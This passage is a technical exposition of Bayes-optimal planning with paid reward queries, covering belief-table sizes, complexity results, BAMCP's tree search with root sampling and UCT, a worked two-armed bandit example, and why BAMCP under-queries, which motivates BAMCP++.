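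For longer horizons, a computer can solve the stopping problem backwards from the last round, storing one value for each belief. With two counts for each coin-like arm, K arms need 2K counts. The counts add up to the number of queries so far, which is at most n in n rounds. The number of possible beliefs is therefore the number of ways to divide n rounds among 2K counts and one extra category for rounds without a query:

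C(n + 2K, 2K)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For two arms and 40 rounds, there are C(44, 4) = 135,751 beliefs. At eight bytes per value, the table takes about one megabyte.

The query-first result also keeps the table smaller. While the agent is still querying, it has seen one result for each round played, so the belief also determines the number of remaining rounds. If the agent could alternate between queried and unqueried rounds, the table would need a separate entry for each combination of belief and remaining rounds, for a total of 1,221,759 in the same problem.

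Krueger and colleagues give the size of the belief problem as O(n^(2K)), meaning it grows no faster than a constant times n^(2K). For large n, the exact count is close to n^(2K)/(2K)!. The O notation omits the divisor because it does not depend on n, but dividing by (2K)! makes the actual count much smaller.

| Problem | Counts in the belief | Possible beliefs | n^(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 40 rounds | 4 | 135,751 | 2.6 × 10⁶ |
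| 5 arms, 100 rounds | 10 | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 10²⁰ |
| 15 state–action pairs, 100 queries | 30 | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 10⁶⁰ |

The Bayes-optimal policy is easy to compute for the two-armed bandit in the first row, with the longest horizon Schulze and Evans used to compare returns, so a planner's results there could be compared with the exact optimum. Schulze and Evans, however, describe the policy as hard to compute, citing Krueger and colleagues, who call exact solution "completely prohibitive in practice".

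Adding arms makes the problem hard to solve exactly. With five arms and 100 rounds, the full table would need about 375 terabytes. If all the arms have the same prior, beliefs that differ only by swapping arms are equivalent, so the number of beliefs falls by a factor of up to 120. This reduces the table to a few terabytes, so this case might still be solvable on a large computer.

No such saving makes the last row tractable. It has the size of the random MDPs in Schulze and Evans's experiments, with five states and three actions. Its 10²⁹ beliefs cover only the rewards, and tracking the agent's current state and the remaining time multiplies this number. If the agent does not know the transitions either, it also needs 75 more counts, one for each of the five possible next states after each of the 15 state–action pairs.

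Ordinary bandits with discounted rewards can be solved without the large table. Each arm gets a score, its Gittins index, that does not depend on the other arms, and the best policy is to pull the arm with the highest score. A problem with K arms therefore splits into K problems with one arm each. Krueger and colleagues point to a known counterexample that rules out such a method for paid queries, because the choice between two arms can depend on the value of a third.

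The table also stays small when observations are very informative. Ambrogioni describes problems with S possible environments in which a single observation reveals the true environment. The agent then has only S + 1 possible beliefs: its prior and certainty in each of the S environments. The two-arm example in the previous section is such a problem, with three possible beliefs.

Some algorithms struggle even when the table is small. Ambrogioni tested a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm, a punishment of −7 in the other, and a cue at the bottom that showed which arm held the reward. There were again only three beliefs. A standard Q-learner that kept a score for every combination of location and belief never learned to visit the cue and collected nothing. An exact planner could easily solve a table of this size, but the Q-learner had to discover by trial and error that moving away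 from the reward first would lead to more reward later.

### What complexity theory proves

The counts show that filling in a table becomes infeasible, but a cleverer exact method might still exist. Complexity theory addresses this question by studying how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length of its description.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares how hard MDPs and POMDPs are to solve. Algorithms can solve MDPs in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Solving a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is one in this class that is at least as hard as every other. Most computer scientists believe that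 such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

The BAMDP is a fully observable MDP, so standard algorithms can solve it in time polynomial in the number of hyperstates. But a few prior parameters and a horizon are enough to describe a problem with 10²⁹ hyperstates. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* treats such compact descriptions as a separate source of difficulty. For some very compact descriptions, finding the optimal policy provably takes more than polynomial time in the length of the description.

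BAMDPs are POMDPs in which the hidden part of the state never changes. A special case can be much easier than the general problem, so the result for POMDPs does not automatically apply to BAMDPs.

Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) showed in *MOMDPs* that planning is no easier in the worst case when the hidden part of the state never changes. They studied conservation programmes in which managers can see the condition of an animal population but do not know which fixed model, from a known list, describes how it will respond to their actions. They proved that deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected return over a finite horizon is still PSPACE-complete.

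The proof by Chadès and colleagues starts from a problem in which a decision-maker has to identify the true state of the world from a list and may ask at most N questions. Each answer narrows the list, and the decision-maker gains utility for identifying the state correctly. Other researchers had already shown that planning the best sequence of questions is PSPACE-hard. The proof turns each possible state of the world into a hidden model, each question into an action and each answer into a visible next state. Any method that could solve the conservation problem efficiently could therefore also plan the questions efficiently.

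The managers in this model see the next state but never the reward. An ARL agent is in the same position if a query costs more than any information could be worth. ARL with a finite list of possible environments therefore includes the problem of Chadès and colleagues as a special case, and is at least as hard. It is also no harder than PSPACE, because it is a finite-horizon POMDP.

This argument does not cover the bandits with independent Beta priors. Their payout rates can take any value between 0 and 1, so there is no finite list of possibilities. Learning about one arm also reveals nothing about another, whereas the hard cases rely on answers that rule out combinations of possibilities. For a fixed number of arms K, the table of counts gives a polynomial-time solution, because n^(2K) is a fixed power of n. The proof does not show how quickly the difficulty must grow as arms are added.

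An approximate answer would often be good enough, but *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Cano et al., 2026) proves that approximating the best return of a finite-horizon POMDP to within a given error is also PSPACE-hard. The proof is about general POMDPs, so it does not rule out efficient approximations for problems in which the hidden part is fixed. The paper also considers an agent that has no prior over its possible starting situations and wants the best guarantee for the worst of them. That problem is in the same complexity class, so giving up the prior does not make planning easier in the worst case, and the best policy may then have to choose some actions at random.

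These results measure the horizon by the number of steps. A stricter measure would count the digits needed to write that number, which is only a few for 1,000, and Brice and colleagues know of no result for that version. Earlier work that they cite showed that no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon POMDP exactly. ARL avoids this problem because its horizon is finite and known.

Another way to reduce the difficulty is to consider only policies with a short description, such as "query every action three times and then stop". *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such policy for a POMDP is complete for NP^PP, a complexity class within PSPACE, so the problem probably still has no polynomial-time solution.

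In practice, exact solvers are slow even on very small problems. Chadès and colleagues tested their approach on a problem involving the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. The problem had two visible states and four models supplied by experts. A standard exact solver took 349 seconds to plan five steps ahead on a 2012-era desktop computer. A version that used the visible part of the state took 107 seconds.

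These solvers compute the value function for every possible belief. Since that function is a maximum of linear functions, one for each complete plan, they have to keep every plan that is best for some belief. The faster version kept 2,052 plans for five steps. A table of counts is more efficient because it contains only beliefs the agent can reach from its actual prior.

### When the agent has learned everything

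A long horizon need not make planning difficult if the agent can learn everything early. Arumugam and Singh (2022) base a measure of difficulty on this idea in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*. They assume that the true environment belongs to a finite list and that the agent's beliefs lie on a fine grid, so the number of hyperstates is finite.

They define the information horizon of a policy as the first step at which the agent is certain to have identified its environment, whatever it has observed on the way. The problem's information horizon, I, is the largest of these values over all policies. From step I onwards, the agent knows which MDP it is in, and solving the MDP for every environment on the list in advance takes little computation.

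Ordinary backward planning over H steps takes a time proportional to

|X| · |A| · |S| · |Θ| · H

where |X|, |A|, |S| and |Θ| are the numbers of hyperstates, actions, ordinary states and possible environments. With the information horizon, the time is proportional to

|Θ| · |S| · |A| · ( |X| · I + |S| · (H − I) )

The large number |X| is now multiplied by I instead of H. For a horizon of 1,000 steps and an information horizon of 10, this makes the dominant part of the calculation a hundred times smaller. The number of hyperstates is unchanged, and Arumugam and Singh accept that exact planning is still intractable.

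In ARL, this measure usually saves no computation. The information horizon is the worst case over all policies, so it is infinite if even one policy never resolves the uncertainty. A policy that never queries is one example, unless the visible transitions reveal the rewards.

Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that considering every policy can be too strict, and suggest using a smaller set. In the example where arm B always gives 1 or always gives 0, we could consider only policies that query B in the first round, so the agent would know its environment by step 2. Restricting the set does not help when rewards are random, like coin flips, because no finite number of successes and failures can rule out any payout rate strictly between 0 and 1. Even an agent that queries in every round never becomes certain.

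They also propose rounding the agent's belief to the nearest point on a coarser grid that includes the points of complete certainty. This reduces the number of hyperstates and can make the information horizon finite, because beliefs close to certainty are rounded to certainty.

Their guarantee for this method requires a very fine grid. If rounding moves a belief by at most δ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's loss at step h is at most

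4δ(H − h)(H − h + 1)²

At the first of 15 steps, the worst-case bound on the loss is 12,600δ. To guarantee a loss smaller than the 0.125 lost by postponing the query in the two-armed bandit, δ would have to be about 0.00001. The grid would then need around 50,000 points for two possible environments and more than a billion for three. The actual loss may be far below the bound.

Rounding carries a particular risk when observations cost money. Arumugam and Singh warn that a grid that is too coarse can make the agent's belief settle too early on the wrong environment. An ordinary agent keeps receiving rewards that may contradict this belief, but an ARL agent that treats the belief as certain has no reason to query, so it may never receive the evidence that would correct it.

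An ARL agent stops querying when reducing its remaining uncertainty is no longer worth the query cost c. In the two-armed bandit at T = 15, this happens after a single query, when its belief about the tested arm is still only Beta(1.5, 0.5) or Beta(0.5, 1.5). In a bandit, the decision to stop is final, so the value of the remaining rounds is their number times the highest mean under the agent's current belief. In an MDP, an agent that has stopped querying in one state may still benefit from querying in another, so the planner has to keep considering queries as long as an answer could be useful.

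## How BAMCP searches over beliefs, and how queries enter the tree

Exact planning fails because it needs a value for every hyperstate, including many that the agent will almost certainly never reach. Monte-Carlo tree search (MCTS) avoids most of this work by simulating possible futures from the agent's current hyperstate and averaging their returns. In 2012, Guez and colleagues adapted MCTS to environments with unknown transitions and called the result Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP). Schulze and Evans later extended BAMCP to paid queries.

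### Tree search and the UCT rule

MCTS needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and samples a next state and reward. Silver and Veness relied on this in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* to plan in problems whose probabilities are too complex to write down, including a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states.

The search stores its results in a tree. Each node is a hyperstate the agent could reach, and the root is its current hyperstate. The tree branches first on the agent's action and then on what the agent observes. For each action at each node, the search records how many simulations have taken it and their average return.

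These records guide later simulations through a rule called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds for trees". At each node, the simulation takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, h, a) + u · √( log N(s, h) / N(s, h, a) )

- Q(s, h, a) is the average return of the simulations that took action a in state s after history h, counted from that point on.
- N(s, h) is the number of simulations that have visited the node, and N(s, h, a) is the number that took action a there.
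- u is the exploration constant, which sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

UCT treats every node as a bandit whose arms are the available actions. An untried action gets an infinite bonus, so the search tries each action once before repeating any.

UCT's bonus is a form of optimism applied to the actions of the BAMDP, not to the unknown rewards. A query is one of those actions, so the search tries it and records what happens afterwards.

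### One simulation, step by step

A BAMCP simulation has five steps:

1. The planner draws one complete environment at random from the agent's current belief. The whole simulation takes place in this environment.
2. Starting at the root, the simulation chooses actions by UCT. The drawn environment produces each next state, and the simulation moves to the matching node.
3. When the simulation reaches a hyperstate that is not yet in the tree, the planner adds it as a new leaf.
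4. From the leaf onwards, a simple policy chooses the actions until the simulation ends. This part is the rollout, and the planner stores no nodes for it.
5. The planner works back up the path and updates the average for each action taken in the tree. If R is the return from that action onwards and N is its new count, then Q becomes Q + (R − Q)/N.

The planner repeats these steps until it runs out of time. The agent then takes the root action with the highest average return, ignoring the bonus. After seeing the real outcome, it updates its belief and searches again. Silver and Veness's planner keeps only the branch of the tree that matches that outcome.

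The rollout gives a leaf its first value estimate, so the rollout policy matters most when there are few simulations. The policy can pick actions at random. Guez and colleagues instead trained a Q-learner on the agent's real experience. Their rollouts took a random action half the time and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise, because a policy that always followed the Q-values would only exploit what the agent already knew.

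The tree keeps separate nodes for histories that lead to the same belief. Guez and colleagues tried merging these nodes but found only a marginal improvement. They explain that UCT tends to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths, so removing the others saves little work.

### Why one draw per simulation is enough

In each simulation, BAMCP draws an environment once, at the root, and never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. Guez and colleagues took this idea, root sampling, from Silver and Veness's planner. A more direct method would update the belief at every node of the simulation and predict the next state from the updated belief.

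For example, suppose an arm pays out with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Of 1,000 simulations that start by querying this arm, about 500 draw each environment. About 400 from the first group and 100 from the second see a success. The node for "queried, saw a success" therefore receives 500 simulations, and in 80 per cent of them the payout rate is 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the same probability:

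(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The tree has sorted the environments into the right proportions without calculating a posterior.

Guez and colleagues prove by induction that this holds at every node. At the root, the environments follow the agent's belief because the planner draws them from it. Now suppose the environments that reach some node follow the posterior for that node's history. The choice of action does not change their proportions, because it depends only on the tree's records and not on which environment the planner drew for this simulation. The records do depend on environments from earlier simulations, but each new draw is independent of those. Each environment then produces a given observation with its own probability, so its share at the next node is proportional to its old share multiplied by that probability. This is Bayes' rule, so the new proportions match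 the new posterior.

The proof fails if a simulation can use its drawn environment to choose an action. If simulations in the example pulled the arm only when its payout rate was 0.8, every simulation that continued past that pull would have a good arm, and the tree's estimate of the pull's value would be far too high.

The proof also requires each observation to come from the drawn environment. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024) had to give up root sampling for this reason in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They plan in continuous spaces, where a randomly drawn next state almost never occurs twice, so every simulation would open a new branch. To limit branching, their search sends many simulations to an existing next state, whatever the drawn environment would have produced. The environments that reach a branch then no longer match the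 posterior there, so their planner updates its belief at each new branch instead. An ARL planner would face the same problem if queried rewards could take any real value.

In *Better Optimism By Bayes*, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014) compare the computation needed for root sampling and for sampling at every node. With M simulations of T steps each, root sampling needs about M draws from the belief and one belief update, while sampling at every node needs about M × T draws and many updates. Root sampling saves little computation for an ARL bandit with Beta beliefs, since an update only adds one to a count. It saves much more when the posterior has no simple formula and the planner has to approximate it.

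### Drawing only what the simulation needs

Sampling even one complete environment can take a lot of computation, because an MDP with many states has a separate set of transition probabilities for every state–action pair. A single simulation visits only a few of these pairs, so BAMCP uses lazy sampling, which draws each unknown quantity when the simulation first uses it and keeps that value until the simulation ends. If the prior links several quantities through shared parameters, the planner draws those parameters first and makes each later draw consistent with the earlier ones.

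In a maze with 264 states, lazy sampling made the planner 35 times faster. Guez and colleagues also tested an infinite grid, where sampling a complete environment is impossible. Each row and column has a hidden parameter, and the probability that a cell contains a reward is the product of its row and column parameters. Seeing one cell therefore changes the agent's belief about its whole row and column. BAMCP could still plan there, and it collected more reward when it had more planning time or a more accurate prior.

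### What the convergence theorem promises

Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's estimate of the root's value converges in probability to nearly the Bayes-optimal value, meaning that large errors become ever less likely as the number of simulations grows. Their problems have no fixed horizon. A reward d steps ahead counts for γᵈ times its size, where γ is a discount factor below 1, and the planner ends a simulation once γᵈ times the largest possible reward, Rmax, falls below a small threshold ε. The limit is within ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum. The theorem requires a suitable exploration constant, and Guez and colleagues give this condition as an example:

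u > Rmax / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the largest possible discounted return, so for γ = 0.95 and rewards up to 1, u would have to exceed 20. Guez and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their main experiments but set u to 3, and they report similar results for u = 0.5, 1 and 5.

The convergence proof first shows that root sampling gives simulations the same distribution as updating the belief at every node would, so BAMCP behaves like UCT applied directly to the BAMDP. It then relies on an earlier proof that UCT converges, from the 2006 work that introduced UCT. But Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the earlier proof is incomplete. It assumes that the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially with the number of simulations, but the returns at a node are not independent, because each simulation's choices further down depend on the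 results of earlier ones.

Shah and colleagues close the gap by replacing the logarithm with a power, so that the bonus is proportional to

N(s, h)^(1/4) / N(s, h, a)^(1/2)

With this bonus, the error after n simulations is of order n^(−1/2), plus a term from the value estimates at the leaves. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reports that the proof of this result covers only deterministic transitions and that a 2025 paper extended it to random ones. BAMCP needs the extension because transitions in a BAMDP are usually random from the agent's point of view. The gap does not mean that ordinary UCT converges to the wrong answer. Coquelin and Munos noted in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007) that UCT's bonus keeps growing for any action the search is not choosing, so the search visits every node infinitely often.

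None of these results guarantees a good decision after a practical number of simulations. Coquelin and Munos constructed a D-step problem in which the planner can stop or continue at each step. Stopping immediately gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, and each further step reduces it by 1/D, but continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. Simulations that continue for a few steps and then stop get lower returns, so UCT concentrates on stopping early and takes extremely long to find the best path.

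Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the original calculation. For a bonus of the form that Shah and colleagues use, the number of simulations before the search first finds the reward of 1 is at least

2^(2^k), where k is D − 2 − 4 log₂ D, rounded down

For D = 32 this is 2¹⁰²⁴, while checking every path of a full binary tree of that depth would take only 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Orseau and Munos give 2¹⁰²⁴ for D = 25, but their formula yields it only at D = 32. Their bound for the logarithmic bonus is even larger. The example is a worst case, and a search that never revisits a finished path would avoid it.

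Guez and colleagues found that BAMCP converges slowly when two actions have nearly equal values, even in a simple bandit. They tested it on a choice between an arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a coin-like arm with an uncertain success rate, for which the exact answer is known. Under the belief Beta(17, 19), the uncertain arm has a mean of only 0.472, but it is still the better choice because of what the agent can learn from it. Its value is 10.088, compared with 10.0836 for the fixed arm. The two-armed ARL bandit also has small gaps, since postponing the first query by one round lowers the value by only 0.125.

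Guez and colleagues also point out that UCT's objective is questionable for planning. UCT limits the reward lost while trying out actions, but simulated reward has no value in itself. In theory, a rule designed only to identify the best root action should suit planning better.

### The 2012 results

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with other planners on four standard problems in which the agent sees its rewards without having to query them. In Double-loop, which has nine states and two actions, BAMCP collected an average total reward of 387.6 over 1,000 steps. The next best method, which adds a bonus to rarely tried actions, collected 386.

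The difference was much larger in Dearden's Maze, where an agent collects flags and delivers them to a goal. Over 20,000 steps, BAMCP earned a reward of 965.2, compared with 671.3 for the next best planner that Guez and colleagues ran. They also quote 817.6 for an older method but don't give its computing time.

The maze gives no reward until the agent has completed a long sequence of correct moves. One competing tree search relied on upper bounds for each node's value, which stayed too high until the search had expanded the tree to the depth of the solution. BAMCP averages simulated returns, so a single successful simulation immediately directs the search towards the right path.

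Guez and colleagues (2014) applied BAMCP to a problem closer to paid feedback. The agent sees a mushroom's features and decides whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5 and eating a poisonous one gives −15, while ignoring a mushroom gives no reward and no information. BAMCP earned a positive return even with no initial examples and a prior that did not match how the real data were generated. Thompson sampling with the same prior did worse.

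### Adding paid queries

In Schulze and Evans's version of BAMCP for ARL, the planner draws both a reward function and transition probabilities at the root. For a Bernoulli bandit, it draws one payout rate per arm.

At each node, the planner can choose any action, with or without a query. An unqueried action always produces the null reward, so the tree branches only on the next state. In a bandit, an unqueried pull leads to a single node. After a queried action, the tree has one branch for each possible pair of reward and next state, and the planner subtracts the query cost c from the return.

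The extra branches make the tree grow quickly. In a two-armed bandit with binary rewards, a node has two children from unqueried pulls and four from queried ones. A complete tree for 15 rounds would have about 470 billion (6¹⁵) paths, although these lead to only 3,876 different beliefs. In an MDP with five states, three actions and binary rewards, a node can have 15 children from unqueried actions and 30 from queried ones.

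Rollouts never query. A rollout policy that doesn't learn during the simulation would choose the same actions whatever a query showed, so querying would only subtract c from the return. Leaving queries out of rollouts does not affect convergence, because the tree eventually covers every history up to the horizon and replaces the rollouts. With a limited number of simulations, however, it is one reason BAMCP tends not to query.

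### Why unseen rewards count

When a simulation takes an unqueried action, the planner still adds the simulated reward to the return. The real agent would earn that reward without seeing it, and the planner averages returns to estimate what the agent earns.

The simulator produces a reward and an observation. The planner adds the reward to the return, but only the observation goes into the simulated agent's history and determines the next node. Silver and Veness also use histories that contain actions and observations but no rewards. They prove that the value of a policy in the original problem equals its value in an MDP over histories, where each reward is the average under the belief at that point.

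Root sampling automatically makes the average reward from unqueried pulls of an arm at a node approximately equal to r̄, the expected reward in the Bellman equation. For example, if the belief about the arm at a node is Beta(1.5, 0.5), the payout rates of the simulations that reach the node average 0.75, so their unqueried pulls of the arm bring an average reward of about 0.75.

The hidden reward from an unqueried pull must not affect later actions in the simulation. If successes and failures led to different nodes, for example, the simulated agent would learn about the arm without querying, and the search would find no benefit in queries.

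### Two simulations by hand

The following example uses the two-armed bandit from the previous section, with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on each arm, c = 0.5 and six rounds. The exploration constant u is 3, and rollouts choose between the arms at random. Suppose the planner has run ten simulations, with the results shown in the table. The UCT score is the average return plus the bonus.

| Action at the root | Simulations (N) | Average return (Q) | UCT score |
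|---|---|---|---|
| A, no query | 3 | 3.00 | 5.63 |
| B, no query | 3 | 2.00 | 4.63 |
| A, query | 2 | 2.50 | 5.72 |
| B, query | 2 | 2.00 | 5.22 |

For the eleventh simulation, the planner draws success rates of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. Querying A has the highest score, so the simulation starts with that action, and the drawn environment produces a success. If both earlier queries of A showed failures, the tree has no node for "queried A, saw 1" yet, so the planner adds one.

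The rollout then plays the remaining five rounds without queries. It pulls A, B, A, A and B and earns 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. The return from the root is the first reward plus these three successes, minus the price of the query:

1 + 3 − 0.5 = 3.5

At the new node, the planner records one simulation of pulling A without a query, with a return of 3. This return excludes the query cost, which the agent paid before reaching the node. At the root, the count for querying A rises to 3, and its average becomes 2.5 + (3.5 − 2.5)/3 = 2.83.

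The root now has 11 visits, and the UCT scores are 5.68 for A without a query, 4.68 for B without a query, 5.52 for A with a query and 5.28 for B with a query. The twelfth simulation therefore pulls A without a query. This time the planner has drawn payout rates of 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B, and the pull succeeds. The reward of 1 counts towards the return, but the history records only the null reward, so a failure would have led to the same node.

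Earlier simulations visited this node but tried only the two versions of pulling A. Both versions of pulling B therefore have an unlimited bonus, so the simulation chooses between them at random and pulls B without a query. The pull earns 0 and leads to a new node, "A unqueried, B unqueried", which the planner adds to the tree. The rollout then earns 0, 1, 0 and 0 in the last four rounds.

The return from the second round onwards is 1, which becomes the first average for pulling B without a query at the middle node. The return from the root is 2 because it includes the unseen success, so the average for pulling A without a query at the root falls to 3 + (2 − 3)/4 = 2.75.

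| Action at the root | After 10 simulations | After 11 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no query | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| B, no query | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A, query | 2.50 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| B, query | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the search stopped here, the agent would query A, which is one of the two Bayes-optimal actions at this horizon, but after so few simulations it would be right only by luck. The exact values are 3.125 for querying either arm and 3 for pulling either arm without a query, a difference of 0.125, while the averages in the table differ by up to 0.83 between arms that are identical under the prior.

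## Why the tree search asks too rarely, and what BAMCP++ changes

BAMCP finds the Bayes-optimal action when given unlimited simulations, but Schulze and Evans found that with a realistic number it queries far too little, even in a two-armed bandit. The main cause is the rollouts, which produce most of the return in early simulations and make every query look as if it loses c for no gain.

### The circle that prevents queries

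BAMCP's rollout policy is a Q-learner trained on the agent's real observations. Schulze and Evans describe a vicious circle with three steps:

1. The Q-learner can learn about rewards only if the agent makes real queries.
2. The agent makes real queries only if queries in its simulations lead to higher returns.
3. A simulated query leads to a higher return only if the rest of the simulation uses the answer, and an untrained rollout does not.

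The two-armed bandit with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on each arm, c = 0.5 and 15 rounds shows how large the effect is. Before the first real query, the Q-learner has seen no rewards, so its scores are arbitrary starting values. The rollout earns 0.5 per round on average, whether it switches between arms or stays with one. Simulations that start with an unqueried pull return 7.5 on average, and simulations that start with a query return 7, although the exact value of querying first is 8.75.

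The rollout ignores even strong evidence. Schulze and Evans point out that after ten pulls of one simulated arm have produced ten rewards, the rollout is just as likely to choose the other arm.

A few real queries don't break the circle. They teach the Q-learner which arm did well, so later rollouts earn more. But the Q-learner's scores stay fixed during a simulation, so this gain is the same whether or not the simulation includes another query. The next query therefore still looks worse than not querying by exactly c. To break the circle, the planner has to change the third step.

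BAMCP can also correct the estimate by growing its tree, because UCT chooses actions separately after each answer. After one query, the better-looking arm earns 0.625 per round on average, which is 0.125 more than the rollout earns. The tree must therefore control four rounds after the query to recover the price, and five before querying looks better than never querying. This takes many simulations because UCT tries all four actions at every new node, including further queries, and the averages include the poor returns from these trials.

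Meanwhile, UCT sends few simulations to the part of the tree that needs to grow. Suppose the averages stay at 7 with a query and 7.5 without, and the exploration constant u is 3. After 10,000 simulations, UCT has tried each queried action about 200 times and each unqueried action about 4,800 times, so only 4 per cent of the simulations have started with a query.

### How many simulations the comparison needs

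Even if play after the query were perfect, the planner would still have to detect a small difference in expected return. Querying one round later, the closest alternative to querying now, lowers the expected return by only 0.125. The calculation below, which is not from Schulze and Evans, estimates how many simulations the planner needs to detect this.

After a query in the first of 15 rounds, the variance of the return has three parts:

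- If the query shows a success, the agent pulls the same arm 14 more times under the belief Beta(1.5, 0.5). The total reward from these pulls has a variance of 14.
- If the query shows a failure, the agent pulls the other arm 14 times under Beta(0.5, 0.5), with a variance of 26.25.
- The average return, after the price, is 11 in the first case and 6.5 in the second. This difference adds a variance of 2.25², or about 5.1.

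The two results are equally likely, so the total variance is (14 + 26.25)/2 + 5.1, or about 25, and the standard deviation is about 5. Querying one round later gives almost the same figure. With N returns for each action, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(50/N). For the gap of 0.125 to equal three standard errors, N must be

9 × 50 / 0.125² = 28,800

The planner therefore needs roughly 30,000 returns per action, or about 115,000 for the four actions at the root. The 1,900 simulations mentioned in the section on exact solutions are only enough to reduce the standard error of a single average to the size of the gap.

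Most of this noise comes from differences between the drawn environments. If the agent pulls one arm 15 times, the variance of the return is 30, but only about 1.9 of that comes from luck within an environment. Trying the competing actions in the same drawn environment would remove much of the noise, but BAMCP tries one root action per simulation and then draws a new environment.

In real simulations, the agent does not play perfectly after the query. Pulling the wrong arm once reduces the reward by 0.25 on average, twice the gap that the planner has to detect. Schulze and Evans likewise explain that querying is optimal only if the agent plays flawlessly afterwards, and that most simulated futures that start with a query are bad. Poor play matters less in simulations without queries, because both arms have a mean of 0.5 when the agent has learned nothing, so neither choice is a mistake.

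### The same failure with free rewards

Schulze and Evans tested whether BAMCP also fails without paid queries. They used Double-Loop, an environment with two loops of length L, where the best policy is to go all the way around the left loop. The agent knows the rewards but not the transitions. At L = 4, this is the nine-state problem on which Guez and colleagues had reported excellent results for BAMCP.

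Schulze and Evans kept Guez and colleagues' exploration constant of 3 and ran 10,000 simulations per decision, but made the loops longer. BAMCP's performance fell rapidly once the loop length L exceeded 4, and by L = 10 it did no better than a simple Q-learner.

They explain the result with the example of an agent that has tried both loops and thinks the end of the left loop is probably the worse destination. Exploring it further can still be worthwhile, because if it turns out to be better, the agent can return there many times. The search accounts for this benefit only if its simulations go around the loop repeatedly. A paid query poses the same difficulty, since the agent pays once and recovers the price over many later rounds.

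A longer loop also makes the reward harder to find, so the test does not isolate this explanation. If going around takes L + 1 steps and each requires the right one of two actions, a random rollout succeeds with probability 1/32 at L = 4 (about 310 times in 10,000) and 1/2,048 at L = 10 (about five times in 10,000). A planner that knew the transitions but used random rollouts would have this problem too. The result does show that BAMCP can fail without null rewards or query costs.

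### Do UCT's worst cases explain the failure?

UCT also has trouble finding the delayed benefit in the previous section's D-step problem, from *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, because only a simulation that continues to the end reaches the full reward of 1. When Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) ran UCT on the ten-step version in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, it recommended stopping immediately for a reward of 0.9.

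The proof by Orseau and Munos shows why the search takes so long. Until it first reaches the end, continuing from any point has always returned at least 1/D less than stopping there. UCT continues only if the bonus for continuing makes up this difference. Because the bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of visits, each node on the path satisfies

visits to the node ≥ exp( visits to the next node / 2D² )

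For D = 20, the node five steps from the root must receive at least 16,384 visits before the search reaches the end. By the formula, the node four steps from the root needs at least e^20.5 visits, or about 780 million, and the node three steps from the root needs a number of visits with more than 425,000 digits. Orseau and Munos also prove a double-exponential lower bound for the selection rule used in the Go-playing program AlphaGo and its successors.

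The two-armed query problem only partly resembles this construction. In both, an action looks bad at first and is worthwhile only if good choices follow it. But in the D-step problem, every correct step except the last lowers the reward for stopping, so the search gets no sign of progress. In the bandit, each round of correct play after a query raises the average return by 0.125, and five such rounds are enough for the query to look worthwhile. The rollouts and the noise therefore explain BAMCP's failure in this bandit better than UCT's worst case does.

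The resemblance to the D-step problem is closer when the agent needs several queries before it would change its choice. Suppose one arm has a known average reward of 0.95 and the other has a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. The unknown arm's posterior mean exceeds 0.95 only after ten successes in a row, when it reaches 10.5/11. A simulation that makes a few queries and then returns to the known arm loses more, on average, with each query, just as stopping later in the D-step problem brings a lower reward. But the query results are random, and ten straight successes have only about an 18 per cent chance under the prior. Orseau and Munos's proof covers deterministic rewards, and they note that randomness would make the analysis much harder.

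Other search methods avoid the trap in the D-step problem. According to *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024), a search that divides its effort more evenly between exploration and exploitation needs at most (D + 1) · 2^D steps, or about 22 million for D = 20. Painter and colleagues propose Boltzmann Tree Search, which chooses simulated actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. It also gives each node the value of its best action, whereas UCT uses the average of all returns.

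Using the best action's value could help with paid queries, because poor trials after a query would no longer lower the query's estimated value. But the highest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate the best action's true value. Painter and colleagues tested their method on grid environments and Go, where the agent does not pay for observations.

### Delayed tree expansion

BAMCP++ keeps UCT and root sampling but makes two changes. The first, delayed tree expansion, addresses the noise. In BAMCP, UCT starts choosing among a node's actions after a single rollout from that node. BAMCP++ first runs several rollouts from the node and pools their returns. Schulze and Evans chose the length of the delay by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the best.

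Pooling makes the estimates less variable, so a query is less likely to look bad because of one or two unlucky returns. With a standard deviation of 5, the average of 25 returns has a standard error of 1, and even the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.5, which is as large as the query cost.

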